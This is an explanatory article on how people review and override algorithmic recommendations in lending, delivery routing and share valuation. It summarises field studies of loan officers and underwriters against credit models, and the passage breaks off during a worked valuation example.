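# Human final decisions on AI recommendations in finance and logistics

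## How a recommendation becomes a decision

Banks, investment firms, warehouses and transport companies use software that proposes actions or estimates, such as lending a business £40,000, valuing a flat at £310,000, sending a van to the northern suburbs or ordering 200 cases of bottled water. Such a proposal, made before anyone acts on it, is a recommendation. In many firms, a person with authority then reviews the recommendation and chooses what to do, which is the final decision. According to *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, an editorial in the journal *Management Science*, algorithms usually enter practice as recommendations that a person can accept, adjust or reject. A final decision that rejects the recommendation or changes its amount, timing or terms is an override. When a recommendation takes effect only after a person has acted on it, there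 is a human in the loop.

Firms have a person make the final decision because they expect that person to have information the software lacks, to catch its mistakes, or at least to answer for the result. How well the person meets these expectations depends a good deal on when they enter the process and what can still be changed by then.

### A loan application and a day's deliveries

A bakery with nine employees asks its bank for £60,000 over five years to buy a second oven. (The bakery and its figures are invented, but the steps are common.) The owner uploads her accounts and a year of bank statements. Software copies the figures into a standard template, which bankers call spreading, and fetches a credit report. The loan officer sees the completed template and can correct a misread number or ask for a missing document. Corrections take the least work at this stage because everything later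 depends on it.

A statistical model fitted to past loans then turns the inputs into a probability that the bakery will default within a year, say 4%. The officer sees this figure or a letter grade, sometimes with the factors that affected it most. She can correct an input and rerun the model, but she cannot change its weights.

So far there is only an estimate. The bank's own rules turn it into an action. A common calculation is

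expected loss = probability of default × share of the debt lost in a default × amount owed

With a 4% probability of default, half the debt lost and £60,000 owed, the expected loss is £1,200 for the year. Suppose the bank's policy caps unsecured loans at this grade at £40,000. The screen now shows "approve, £40,000, five years", and the officer may not be able to see that the reduction came from the policy cap rather than the bakery's accounts. Within her authority limit, she can accept, decline, raise the amount, shorten the term or ask for security. Above it, she needs a senior colleague's approval. The bank records her final decision and either pays out the loan or sends a refusal, for which the law may require specific reasons.

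Larger loans follow a similar path with more documents. Legal 500's *What AI Underwriting Means For Corporate Lenders* (2026) describes corporate borrowers whom software has scored, risk-rated and benchmarked before the relationship banker calls them. The article also describes how AI recommendations can enter the process without anyone choosing to use them. A bank buys a tool for spreading financial statements. The tool begins to flag loan conditions that the borrower is close to breaching, then to draft parts of the credit memo. Eventually, risk ratings change with its output, although nobody has updated the credit policy. This is a lawyer's scenario rather than a measured case, but it explains why a loan officer may not know which parts of a file are already recommendations.

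In the evening, a depot with eight vans starts planning deliveries for the next day's 140 orders. Software places each address on a map, looks up weights and promised time windows, and estimates driving and unloading times. The dispatcher sees the order list with warnings next to doubtful entries and can correct an address or move an order to another day.

Next, an optimiser assigns orders to vans and sequences each van's stops. Let c(i,j) be the cost of driving from stop i to stop j, and let x(i,j) be 1 if a van makes that trip and 0 otherwise. The program looks for the plan with the smallest total of c(i,j) × x(i,j), while ensuring that each customer is visited once, no van exceeds its capacity, arrivals fall inside the promised windows and no shift exceeds its legal length. A single van can visit 20 stops in about 2.4 billion billion sequences, so the software checks only some of the possibilities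 and returns a very good plan, usually without proof that it is the cheapest.

The dispatcher sees eight coloured routes, arrival times and a total cost. He can drag a stop to another van, assign a customer to a particular driver, add a vehicle or run the program again. He often makes such changes to satisfy an implicit constraint, a rule that planners follow but nobody wrote into the software. When he releases the plan, it goes to the drivers' handheld devices. At many firms the drivers can still change the order of stops on the road, so someone who never saw the whole plan may make the final decision on a route.

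The dispatcher gets feedback much sooner than the loan officer. When he moves a stop, the screen immediately shows the software's estimate of how much worse the route becomes, and by the next evening he knows whether the vans ran late. The loan officer waits months or years to learn whether £60,000 was too much to lend, and if she declines the loan, she never finds out.

### Predictions, plans and drafts

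The software in these cases is of different kinds, and each kind goes wrong in its own way.

A predictive model estimates something unknown, such as default risk or next week's demand. Its errors are hard to see in a single case, so a loan officer learns very little about a model from one bad loan that had a good score. If the model gives each of 100 bakeries a 4% risk of default and four of them default, its estimate was right, even for those four. The estimate is wrong when the default rate for the whole group differs from it. This happens when conditions have changed since the training data was collected, when new applicants differ too much from past borrowers, or when the inputs leave out an important fact.

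An optimiser searches for the cheapest plan that satisfies the stated constraints. When the plan fails, it is usually because the problem entered into the optimiser differs from the real one. A travel time may hold only outside school hours, a rule about which lorry fits under which bridge may be missing, or the cost formula may leave out customers' annoyance. A good optimiser can make such gaps worse, since it will use any freedom the constraints leave open. Some designers respond by offering more than one plan. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* summarises work in which Lian and colleagues let officials of the San Francisco school district explore thousands of near-optimal timetables for school start times. The officials could weigh things that nobody had managed to state as constraints, and the district chose a timetable that saves $5 million a year.

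Systems built on language models read documents and draft analyses, and some, usually called agents, also take actions in other software. Legal 500 lists invented content and statements with no traceable source as added risks of the drafting systems. For agents, it lists open questions about what they have authority to do, when they must stop and who keeps the log. An invented figure in a fluent credit memo is harder to catch than a plainly absurd score. A single commercial platform may combine scoring, drafting and acting, so reviewers have to ask which kind of output they are looking at.

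*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compares a formula and a language model on 1,320 stock-ordering problems, 600 of them from real sales data. The formula estimated average demand and its spread from all past sales and ordered up to a target level. It did well when demand was stable or delivery times were long but predictable, and badly when demand jumped or a shipment never came. The language model detected such changes and could use general knowledge, such as that swimwear sells in summer, but it sometimes failed to count goods already on the way or misread random noise as a real shift. On a normalised reward scale, the formula scored 0.445 and the model 0.494. When the model was given the formula's recommendation and could override it, the score was 0.538. These scores come from Gemini 3 Flash, a small, fast model that Google has since updated, so its particular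 weaknesses may have shrunk. The more lasting finding is that the formula and the model made different mistakes, which is why combining them improved the result.

### When the person acts

The plainest way to tell one arrangement from another is to ask what happens if the person does nothing.

When a person must approve each recommendation, nothing happens until they do. No loan is issued to a bakery, and delivery vans stay in the yard. This arrangement gives people the most control but takes the most labour, and when volumes are high, reviewers may approve cases with a click and little scrutiny.

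Where a person supervises and may step in, the recommendation takes effect unless they stop it. A warehouse system might reorder stock all day while a planner watches a dashboard and stops orders that look wrong. The planner has to notice the problem in time, usually with the help of alerts, but people can stop responding to alerts. In loan monitoring, Legal 500 warns that badly tuned thresholds and growing queues can get managers used to inaction, until they ignore serious warnings.

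When a person handles only escalated cases, the system decides most cases without human review. A lender might automatically approve applications below 2% default risk, refuse those above 10% and send the rest to an officer. However well the officer judges those, they will never see an application that the model wrongly scored at 1%. Much of the authority over lending has therefore moved to whoever set the two thresholds.

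Baek and colleagues also compared close control with looser supervision in a classroom experiment, in which 69 participants each played a stock-ordering game under several arrangements in random order. When participants saw the language model's recommendation and reasoning and then placed every order themselves, they scored 0.534 on average. When the system placed the orders and they could only give it guidance every four periods, they scored 0.464, no better than the system's 0.482 without a human. The participants were students managing three products with no other work to do, so the gap may not carry over to a planner responsible for 5,000 items. Still, the result suggests that occasional guidance works less well than deciding each case, at least when people have time to do so.

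### Practice in 2026

The best official evidence for finance comes from Britain, where the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises the conduct of financial firms, published their fourth survey on the subject, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), in October 2026. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 105 firms answered the detailed questions about agents. Of these, 80% used agents to support decisions, 46% had agents that carry out actions within preset rules, and 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions. Only 2% had agents that start and complete actions with little real-time human involvement. The shares overlap because one firm can use several kinds of agent. Even counting plans for the coming year, no more than 9% expected agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve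 outcomes for customers.

These numbers describe only the firms that replied, as Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out. They also count firms, while a bank's customer is more concerned with the share of decisions that a person looks at. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) came closer to measuring that by counting uses of AI, of which 55% involved some automated decision-making and 2% were fully autonomous. The two 2% figures measure different things, so their match doesn't prove that nothing has changed. The FCA's *The Mills Review* (July 2026) describes firms moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them.

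Many reviewers work with software their employer does not understand well. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built, but only 24% for systems they had bought.

No survey covers logistics in comparable detail, and general surveys show lower AI use there than in finance. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 33.9% of finance and insurance firms used AI in early May 2026, compared with 19.8% of all firms. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, which draws on the same national survey, lists transportation among the sectors that lag. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that distribution and sourcing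 were among the business functions where firms were least likely to use AI. Across all sectors, 66% of the firms using AI used it solely to assist with tasks. About one in ten businesses answered that survey.

The low figures for transport probably understate how often a dispatcher faces a recommendation. *AI in Logistics* (2025), on the trade blog Talking Logistics, notes that transport and warehouse software has contained optimisation and simple machine learning for years, so companies use AI "whether they know it or not". A depot manager who has used a route optimiser since 2010 may well tell a survey that the depot does not use AI. For newer AI projects, *AI Is Already Moving the Logistics Industry Forward*, by the consultancy BCG, reports that about 40% of logistics providers are beyond the pilot stage and one in ten has AI in core operations at scale. Consultancies sell such projects,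 so these figures deserve some caution.

### Hard, soft and private information

If the person is to improve on the recommendation, the improvement has to come from somewhere, and most often people point to information.

Hard information consists of facts that can be recorded as numbers or categories and checked without knowing who collected them, such as the bakery's overdraft on 30 June. Soft information depends on conversation, context or judgement and loses meaning when reduced to a number. After an hour in the bakery, the officer may believe that the owner understands her costs and that the head baker will stay. If the officer enters "management quality: 4 out of 5", the entry omits most of what she learned. Unlike a scorecard, a language model can read her visit notes, but it has no access to what she didn't write down.

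Private information is anything relevant that the person knows and the system was not given. Suppose a customer rings the dispatcher to say that his loading bay will close at noon tomorrow. This is hard information, and it is private only until the dispatcher enters it as a time window. Entering it is often better than moving the stop by hand, because the optimiser can then rearrange all eight routes around it, while a manual change may disrupt the rest of the van's day. Soft information can seldom be entered this way. Balakrishnan and colleagues, also in the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, start from the observation that people sometimes know valuable things the algorithm cannot access, but that their overrides still often make the result worse.

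### Meehl and the broken leg

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), long before any of this software existed, the American psychologist Paul Meehl asked when a person should depart from a formula. He compared two ways of combining facts about a person into a forecast, such as whether a prisoner would reoffend or a student would pass. In clinical prediction an expert weighs the facts mentally, while in statistical prediction a formula or table combines them the same way every time. In all but one of the roughly twenty studies Meehl reviewed, the formula did at least as well as the experts. William Grove and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2000 with 136 studies from psychology and medicine. They found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and that this advantage held regardless of how experienced the experts were.

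Meehl accepted that people should sometimes override the formula. In his example, an equation gives a 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the family doctor then reports that the professor has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would abandon the 90% estimate. A rare, decisive fact like this, which makes a normally good prediction wrong in one case, is now called a broken-leg cue. The fracture justifies an override because anyone can check it, its effect on an evening out is hardly in dispute, and the equation had no term for it.

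Most reasons for overriding a recommendation are weaker than that. If the officer learns that the council will close the bakery's street for eight months from Monday, she has a reason close to the broken leg. That the owner seemed nervous at the interview is a weaker reason, because the 4% is an average over all the past borrowers whose figures looked like the bakery's, and many of them were nervous too. To depart from it, she would need grounds to think that nervous owners default more often than calm ones with the same accounts, and few officers have been able to count the defaults in each group.

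In a 1989 review, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who were free to overrule a formula did so too often, making more wrong corrections than right ones. At least one study of lending was more encouraging, a field experiment by Wang and colleagues that the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* also describes. Evaluators working with an algorithm judged loan applications better than the evaluators or the algorithm did alone, and the gain was larger when evaluators overrode the algorithm because they had spotted inconsistencies in its output.

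## Deciding on a loan after the model has assessed it

The bakery's loan officer now has the model's estimate of a 4% chance of default and its recommendation to lend £40,000 of the £60,000 requested. She can learn things about the bakery that the model wasn't given, and several research teams have tried to measure what such knowledge is worth to a lender. Their results seem to conflict at first, because in some studies officers add profit to what the software recommends, while in others they do worse than the software alone.

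### What credit models leave out

Suppose the bakery's statements show £15,000 leaving the account in one week of March, and a flour supplier has filed a court claim against the owner. A credit model can use both facts and will probably raise its risk estimate, but its data usually doesn't include the reasons behind them. The £15,000 may have paid for a new shopfront or settled an old debt to a relative. The supplier may be chasing an unpaid bill, or the owner and supplier may disagree about flour that arrived damp.

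*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies the notes in which loan officers at a Chinese lender justified their decisions. The officers gave reasons for lawsuits and odd cash flows, and also wrote about the prospects of the business, help from the borrower's family, and who had referred the borrower. One noted that a borrower had a stable customer base and was training apprentices to reach new markets. Another wrote that a client's two daughters had little debt and were willing to support the business. According to a third note, a client's debts had grown for two years mainly because he was renovating the family homestead, and the work was now finished.

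These officers learned such things in an online meeting of about 30 minutes with the applicant and the employee who had prepared the application. *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* (Liu, 2020) describes another Chinese lender, where field staff photographed the owner, the premises and the stock. Officers there could also phone the borrower, relatives or coworkers, and said they did so in about half of cases.

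A loan officer can get an explanation from a borrower more easily than she can check it. Documents can support some explanations. A builder's invoices should match the payments out of the account, and court documents give the sum in dispute and the hearing date. A son's promise to help is worth more once the officer has seen his credit report, and more again if he signs a guarantee. The officer still has to judge whether the owner understands her own costs, and a second opinion can help if it comes from someone with no stake in the answer. One officer in the Chinese notes asked Ms. Pan, a colleague who had handled an earlier application from the borrower's spouse, and she called the couple generally credible. But Ms. Pan was a customer officer, and the company judged her department mainly by the number of loans approved.

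The officer should also ask whether the model already reflects what she has learned. The Chinese lender's model uses more than 20,000 variables, including the central bank's credit registry and records of personal spending. If the bakery has been selling well, its receipts already show it, and an officer who raises the loan for that reason counts the same fact twice. But a contract to supply a hotel from next month is new information.

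### A lender that brought its officers back

The company that Chen and colleagues studied has tried three ways of deciding on loans. From 2016 to 2020, its loan officers assessed every application. From 2021 to mid-2023, software decided alone. Then regulators capped the company's interest rates at 24%, so the software could no longer make up for high risk by charging more. Competition was also pushing the company to lend to a wider range of small businesses, whose records contain less useful information. The company hired experienced officers from other lenders and gave them the final decision.

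The model produces a report that recommends approving or refusing the loan. The report includes an amount, an interest rate and a term even when it recommends refusal. The company then assigns the application to an officer at random, so officers can't choose the easy cases. After the meeting, the officer decides and must write down the reasons and any new information. Approval opens a line of credit, which clients draw on four times on average.

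Chen and colleagues analysed 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The average profit per loan was CNY 13,153, about 9% more than the estimated CNY 12,109 if the company had followed the AI. The average officer approved 792 loans that year, so the gain of CNY 1,044 per loan would come to roughly CNY 827,000 per officer, before deducting the officer's salary and bonus.

The officers' contribution varied widely from loan to loan. To compare loans of different sizes, Chen and colleagues divided each gain or loss by the amount the client drew. The mean contribution was 0.2% of that amount, with a standard deviation of about 6%, and the officers lowered the value of about 43% of loans. Even after the researchers trimmed the extremes, contributions ranged from a loss of almost 24% to a gain of about 11%.

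### How the AI's profit was estimated

Nobody observed what the AI's loans would have earned. Chen and colleagues calculated it, and one of their own examples shows how much depends on the method. They define profit as

profit = present value of payments + present value of recoveries after default − amount drawn

In one example, the AI recommended a limit of CNY 100,000 at 15.8% interest. The officer approved CNY 200,000 at 13.8%, the client drew CNY 100,000, and the company made CNY 5,933. To estimate the profit under the AI's terms, the researchers assumed that the client would have drawn half as much with half the limit. The company would then have made CNY 3,491 on a loan of CNY 50,000, repaid on the same schedule at the higher rate. The researchers therefore credited the officer with the difference of CNY 2,442.

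But the client drew only CNY 100,000, which the AI's limit would also have allowed. If she would have drawn the same amount either way, the profit from following the AI doubles to CNY 6,982, and the officer's decision cost the company CNY 1,049.

Chen and colleagues defend their assumption by noting that each extra yuan of credit limit is associated with about 0.90 yuan of extra borrowing. The association is strong, but officers presumably grant higher limits to clients who want more money, so it doesn't show how much borrowing the limit itself caused. The researchers also tried the opposite assumption, that clients borrow a fixed amount whenever the limit permits. Under that assumption, they retested which circumstances help or hurt an officer's decisions, but they did not report the average gain.

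The same method can overstate the loss from cautious lending. If the AI recommends CNY 200,000, the officer cuts this to CNY 50,000, and the client repays in full, the calculation assumes that the client would have borrowed and repaid four times as much. It therefore counts the cut as a large loss, even if the client could repay only because the debt was smaller.

In 61% of the sample, the officer approved a loan that the AI had recommended refusing. For these cases the researchers assumed that the company would have lent the AI's suggested amount to somebody else, at the previous month's average rate and with the same repayment record as the actual borrower. The estimate therefore omits any gain from refusing borrowers who later failed to pay on time. This matters less at this company than it would at most banks, because it recovers the principal on nearly every loan. Its collectors may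 contact a debtor's relatives and business associates, and China has no personal bankruptcy. Extra lending nearly always looks profitable when a lender can expect its principal back, but it may not be for a bank that loses half the debt when a borrower's business fails.

The officers lent more than the AI recommended, approving CNY 161,846 on average instead of CNY 126,947, and for about 25 months instead of 17. They charged 14.5% interest, while the AI recommended 18.2%. Differences in loan size alone account for 37% of the variation in the officers' contribution, and differences in interest rate for about 4%. Average profit was about 8.1% of the average credit limit for the officers and about 9.5% for the AI. This comparison is rough because clients need not use their whole limit, but it suggests that the officers' advantage would shrink or disappear at a lender that is short of funds and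 has other borrowers waiting.

Finally, the sample contains only approved loans, because privacy law bars the company from keeping rejected applications. The company says officers rarely refuse a loan that the AI has approved, so the missing applications should mostly be ones that both rejected. But if officers did refuse some borrowers who would have repaid, the sample would not show those mistakes, a problem known as selective labels.

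Given these points, the gain of CNY 1,044 is a plausible estimate for one lender with money to lend and strong powers to collect debts. The points cast less doubt on the comparisons between loans, which show when officers did better or worse than their own average.

### When the officers added or lost value

The table gives these comparisons in yuan per CNY 100,000 drawn. A figure of +460 means the officers' contribution was CNY 460 higher on loans with that feature than on other loans. The last two columns split the year at 1 July 2024, when the company changed how it evaluates officers.

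| Feature of the loan | Share of loans | Whole year | Jan–Jun | Jul–Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer's comment is among the longest quarter | 25% | +366 | +263† | +479 |
| Comment discusses business prospects | 14% | +215 | +22† | +466 |
| Comment mentions family support | 13% | +460 | +204† | +787 |
| Comment explains a lawsuit or odd cash flow | 15% | +440 | +404 | +483 |
| Existing client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34% | +219 | +267 | +154† |
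| Officer and borrower come from the same province | 5% | −998 | −1,569 | −306† |
| Customer officer works in a remote area | 13% | −596 | −884 | −203† |
| Officer is behind on approvals that day | 41% | −700 | −597 | −937 |
| Borrower has loans from other lenders | 38% | −1,465 | −1,324 | −1,718 |
| Officer asked for documents the AI had processed | 18% | −481 | −353 | −737 |
| Approval came at a peak hour | 26% | −233 | −1† | −603 |
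| Approval came just before or after a holiday | 5% | −385 | −221† | −846 |

† Too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

The first five rows cover types of soft information, each of which helps modestly. Some of the benefit depends on the officers' larger loans. If clients are assumed to draw a fixed amount, only referrals and explanations of lawsuits or cash flows still make a measurable difference. Family support and referrals may be worth more in China than elsewhere. Chen and colleagues cite a saying that sons pay their father's debts, and note that a person who refers a friend implicitly vouches for him.

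The next three rows concern agency problems, which are conflicts between a loan officer's interests and the company's. Officers might know more about borrowers from their home area, yet they did worse with them, so leniency seems to have outweighed any extra knowledge. Remote areas matter because loan officers are supposed to visit the customer officers who prepare applications and check that they represent borrowers honestly, and long journeys probably mean fewer visits.

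Chen and colleagues interpret the rows on other lenders and repeated documents as signs of algorithm aversion. One officer told them that "with more than ten years of experience, we have better judgement than the model". This interpretation is debatable. Borrowers with several loans are complicated cases, which the officers may handle badly whatever they think of the model. Asking to see a bank statement again may be ordinary diligence, and its effect weakens when the analysis includes all twelve features. The last two rows are proxies for mental fatigue, and their effects over the whole year are among the smaller ones.

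Four of these findings hold up, at least weakly, in every version of the analysis. Officers do better when they have an explanation for a lawsuit or a strange cash flow. They do worse with applications from remote areas, when they are behind on approvals, and with borrowers who owe money elsewhere. But all twelve features together, along with the month, the industry and the officer, explain only 3% of the variation. A manager can use these features to improve the process but not to predict which individual decisions will go wrong.

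### Pay and targets

In the first half of 2024, the company paid officers a fixed salary and a bonus, and gave no explicit weight to how their loans performed. The department that approved loans shared an executive with the department that brought them in. The company had also installed a large screen in the meeting room that showed each officer's approvals in real time, to create peer pressure. From 1 July, it evaluated officers equally on the number of loans they approved and the default rate on loans they had approved in the previous 12 months.

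Once defaults counted in their evaluation, officers made better use of what they knew about business prospects and families. Losses on borrowers from the officer's home province and from remote areas became too small to detect. But being behind on approvals did more harm than before, perhaps because half of the evaluation still depended on the number of loans. Losses also grew on borrowers with several loans and at peak hours. Chen and colleagues suggest that officers who had more to lose from a bad loan relied less on the AI and found each decision more tiring.

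The changes, good or bad, cannot all be attributed to the policy. Every officer came under it at once, with no comparison group, and the company separated the two departments at around the same time. The officers had also gained six months' experience working with the AI. Later loans were more likely to drop out of the sample because repayments were still outstanding, which probably explains why it contains 11,375 loans from the first half of the year and only 7,115 from the second.

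American car loans offer clearer evidence on incentives. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) studies a large lender that competes with others to finance cars sold by dealers. In a discussion of the paper, Indarte (2021) reports that the lender's underwriters, the employees who approve and price loans, earned about $41 per contract on average, plus quarterly pay that depended on how their loans performed. For high-risk borrowers, a loan above 125% of the car's value needed special permission and a higher interest rate. An underwriter who wanted to win the business therefore had a reason to keep a risky borrower's loan just below that threshold.

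The underwriters' loans clustered just under the 125% limit. In that narrow band, their usual discount relative to the lender's automated system grew by 0.27 percentage points, and their borrowers were riskier. Jansen and colleagues found that after three years, the default rate in this range was 8 percentage points lower for the system's loans than for the underwriters'. The system applied the same limit but, unlike the underwriters, earned no commission.

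### Car loans with and without an underwriter

These figures come from a randomised experiment. From 2013 the lender sent each application either to a human underwriter or to the automated system, with equal probability. About 2 million applications from 4,000 dealers led to roughly 140,000 loans. The loans the system approved were 10.2% more profitable than those the underwriters approved and had 6.8% fewer defaults. Profit was 2.7 percentage points higher than the underwriters' 26.4% of the amount lent, and the default rate was 1.6 points lower. The system also charged 0.44 percentage points more interest.

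The underwriters and the system did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. As loans became more complex, the underwriters' results got worse while the system's stayed fairly steady, even though unusual cases leave more room for human judgement. Jansen and colleagues measured complexity by how inaccurate default forecasts tend to be for that type of loan.

The system's advantage may come partly from setting interest rates more finely. According to the online appendix by Jansen and colleagues, underwriters followed guidelines that sorted borrowers into risk tiers, each with its own interest rate. The system put the same kinds of facts into an equation, so it charged different rates to borrowers at opposite ends of a tier, who would have received the same rate from an underwriter.

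Only about 13% of the loans had reached the end of their original term when the study ended, so the researchers had to estimate future payments on those still running. The profit gap among the older loans was almost the same, at 2.5 points, which makes a serious error in the estimates less likely. Indarte raised two other doubts. The researchers had details only of accepted loans, so they could not check directly whether both sides received similar applicants. Complex loans may also be easier to manipulate, in which case some of what looks like limited skill would be a response to pay.

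Indarte also asked whether the result would hold for small-business loans, where soft information matters more. The experiment cannot show whether it would. It compared a person with a machine, each deciding alone, and no underwriter reviewed the machine's recommendation.

### How officers misread the figures

Liu's study of the second Chinese lender separates how loan officers handle hard information from what they learn by talking to people. The data cover more than 30,000 small-business loans from 2011 to 2015, when the lender had no scoring algorithm. The lender assigned borrowers to officers at random. It charged everyone about the same interest rate, so the officers' main choice was how much to lend.

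Liu trained a model on part of the data to predict repayment, then tested it on the rest by redistributing the loans. Within each month, the borrower with the lowest predicted risk received the largest loan the officers had made, the next safest received the second largest, and so on. No one received more than they had asked for, and the lender's total outlay could not rise. This raised the lender's profit by at least 38%. Like the AI's profit in the study by Chen and colleagues, this figure is calculated, and it depends on an estimate of how loan size affects repayment. The result is still hard to dismiss because the design is cautious and the gain comes only from matching existing loans to different borrowers.

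To see where the officers went wrong, Liu built a second set of models that imitated each officer's decisions. The repayment model had found 147 useful variables, while individual officers used between 25 and 56. The officers also mostly added up separate signals and missed combinations, such as a level of education that matters in one industry but not in another.

The loan officers also overreacted to extremely bad accounting figures, such as a collapse in cash flow, and lent too little to borrowers who had them. Among borrowers who later defaulted, 28% had at least one such figure, compared with 16% of those who repaid. Such a figure is a real warning, but most borrowers repay, and many good borrowers also have a bad figure.

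Pay does not seem to fully explain the officers' mistakes. Their bonuses and promotions depended on the revenue from their loans, which might tempt them to lend too much. But they lent too little to good borrowers as well as too much to bad ones, and a wish to lend more would not explain why they lent too little.

The same striking figures also prompted officers to gather more soft information, typically by phoning the borrower to ask what had happened. Liu measured soft information as the part of an officer's decision that the recorded facts could not explain, and this part strongly predicted how the loan turned out. When cash flow fell suddenly, officers therefore had good reason to speak to the borrower before deciding whether to cut the loan.

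### Letting lenders adjust the score

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) randomly varied how much freedom people had to depart from a recommendation, which none of the studies so far did. Its 428 lenders were suppliers who let business customers pay later, a practice known as trade credit. All used Credit2B, a platform whose model predicts whether a customer will pay late and recommends a credit limit. The researchers gave a randomly chosen half of the lenders a slider, set at the recommended limit, and told them to move it up or down to include their "expertise and private information". The other half saw only the model's figures. They could still depart from these, but had no built-in way to do so.

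After the change, lenders with the slider increased their departures from the recommended limits by 18% more than lenders without it did. They moved credit between customers without expanding the total, and their increases tended to be larger than their cuts. Their portfolios later showed better payment behaviour and credit scores than those of the other lenders.

The improvement in credit risk came entirely from private firms with neither published accounts nor a social media profile. The slider made no detectable difference for listed companies or for private firms that were active on social media. The model could already use what those firms had published, so the lenders had little to add.

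Where several lenders competed for the same customer, those with the slider ended up with worse credit risk but a larger increase in sales orders. Was that a mistake? A supplier may sensibly accept some late payments to win a good customer, and the model predicts only late payment. A sales manager chasing a target would produce the same pattern, though, and the researchers could not see the lenders' incentives. They also followed the lenders for a fairly short time. Trade credit is a narrow case as well, since it lasts only briefly, usually has no stated interest rate and comes with a sale of goods. (Costello sits on the platform's advisory board, as the paper discloses.)

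### Long relationships and the Covid shock

The studies above follow loans over a few years of fairly ordinary conditions. In the Bank for International Settlements working paper *Artificial intelligence and relationship lending*, Gambacorta, Sabatini and Schiaffi (2025) studied what happens when conditions change suddenly. They matched Italian loan records from 2019 and 2020 with a survey showing which banks used AI to assess borrowers. Of the 124 banks, nine were using it at the start of 2019, and five more started during the period.

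The researchers used the length of a bank's relationship with a firm as a proxy for soft information, since a longer relationship gives the bank more chances to learn about the firm. They compared loans to the same firm from different banks in the same quarter to separate the bank's behaviour from the firm's needs.

In 2019, banks without AI gave their long-standing borrowers less new credit and charged them higher interest. A bank that knows a firm well has some power over it, because other banks know less about the firm and may hesitate to lend, so the firm cannot easily leave. Economists call charging this extra interest rent extraction, and banks with AI did much less of it. For relationships of equal length, growth in their term loans (loans with a fixed repayment date) was at least 1.2% higher, and their rates were lower.

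When the pandemic reached Italy, banks without AI increased term lending to their long-standing borrowers by about 1.4% relative to normal times and cut those borrowers' rates by 0.09 percentage points. Banks with AI showed no significant change in either. Their terms during the crisis were about the same as other banks', but their long-standing clients did not get the extra help that a long relationship brought elsewhere. The typical difference between a shorter and a longer relationship was associated with 5% growth in a firm's term loans during the crisis, but only 2% if a bank with AI was the firm's main lender and supplied half its credit.

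These results concern whole banks, and the survey did not record how often loan officers overrode a score. The method also required firms with at least two lenders, so it left out businesses that depend on a single bank, for which a relationship probably matters most. Still, the findings show that a bank can use private information at the borrower's expense, and that a long relationship can work as a kind of insurance, in which the firm pays more in good years and gets support in bad ones. A recommendation based on the firm's current figures may not give the bank that advantage or the firm that insurance.

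### Why these results can all be true

In the studies by Jansen and colleagues and by Liu, the algorithm weighed recorded facts better than people did. In the studies by Chen and colleagues and by Costello and colleagues, software had already weighed the recorded facts before anyone considered changing its recommendation. People could improve the recommendation by adding new information, but could make it worse by weighing the same facts again. A loan officer who is worse than the model at weighing facts can therefore still improve on its recommendation.

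The details support this account. The officers in the study by Chen and colleagues did worst with borrowers who had several loans, and the car lender's underwriters fell furthest behind on complex applications. Both kinds of case were difficult largely because of the figures. The suppliers with the slider did best with firms that had almost no public record. The clustering below 125% and the company's July 2024 policy suggest that incentives also affect the results.

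One of the two randomised experiments compared a machine with a person working alone, and the other varied how much freedom people had to adjust a model. Neither tested small-business lending by having officers interview half the applicants and following the AI's recommendation for the rest. Until a lender does that, estimates of how much an officer contributes will depend on assumptions like those behind the CNY 12,109 figure. Liu's lender had no algorithm, and a newer system that can read an officer's notes or interview the borrower may take over some of what these officers contributed.

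For the bakery, the studies suggest that the officer should leave the weighing of accounts and credit history to the model unless an input is wrong. Her fairly narrow task is to ask about the £15,000 and the supplier's claim, get the invoices and court papers, and consider whether the answers change the risk. If the money paid for a shopfront and the claim is for £900, she may have grounds to treat the bakery as safer than its grade implies. But the £40,000 limit came from the bank's cap on unsecured loans at that grade. Better evidence about the risk might justify a higher grade, and a guarantee from the owner's son would give the bank someone else to collect from. A good impression of the owner does neither, and the officer should be especially wary of relying on one late in the afternoon when she is two approvals behind her colleagues.

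## Deciding on a forecast, valuation or investment recommendation

An analyst reviewing a forecast for a company listed on the stock exchange has fewer chances to find private information than the bakery's loan officer, who could phone the owner and learn something no other lender knew. In the United States, Regulation FD generally bars listed companies from giving important news to selected people before everyone else. The software's forecast and the analyst's review are therefore based on mostly the same reports, so when she improves on the forecast, it is often because she understands a figure better than the software does.

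### A one-off gain in a valuation

Suppose software values a haulage company at £18 a share and recommends buying the shares because they trade at £14. It calculated the value with a common shortcut, multiplying the year's profit after tax by a number taken from similar companies, in this case 15. A profit of £12 million gives a value of £180 million, or £18 for each of the 10 million shares.

The analyst finds in the notes to the accounts that the company sold an old depot in December for £9 million. The depot's book value was £4 million, so the company recorded a gain of £5 million, or £4 million after tax. Multiplying the whole profit by 15 treats this one-off gain as if it would recur every year.

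Because of the sale, the company also now rents a replacement depot, which will cost £0.4 million a year after tax. It still holds the £8 million left from the sale after tax and doesn't need it to run the business, so this cash adds to the value of the shares.

| £ million, except per share | Software | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Profit after tax | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Less gain on the depot | – | −4.0 |
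| Less rent on the new depot | – | −0.4 |
| Profit likely to recur | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| Multiplied by 15 | 180 | 114 |
| Plus spare cash from the sale | – | 8 |
| Value of all shares | 180 | 122 |
| Value per share | £18.00 | £12.20 |

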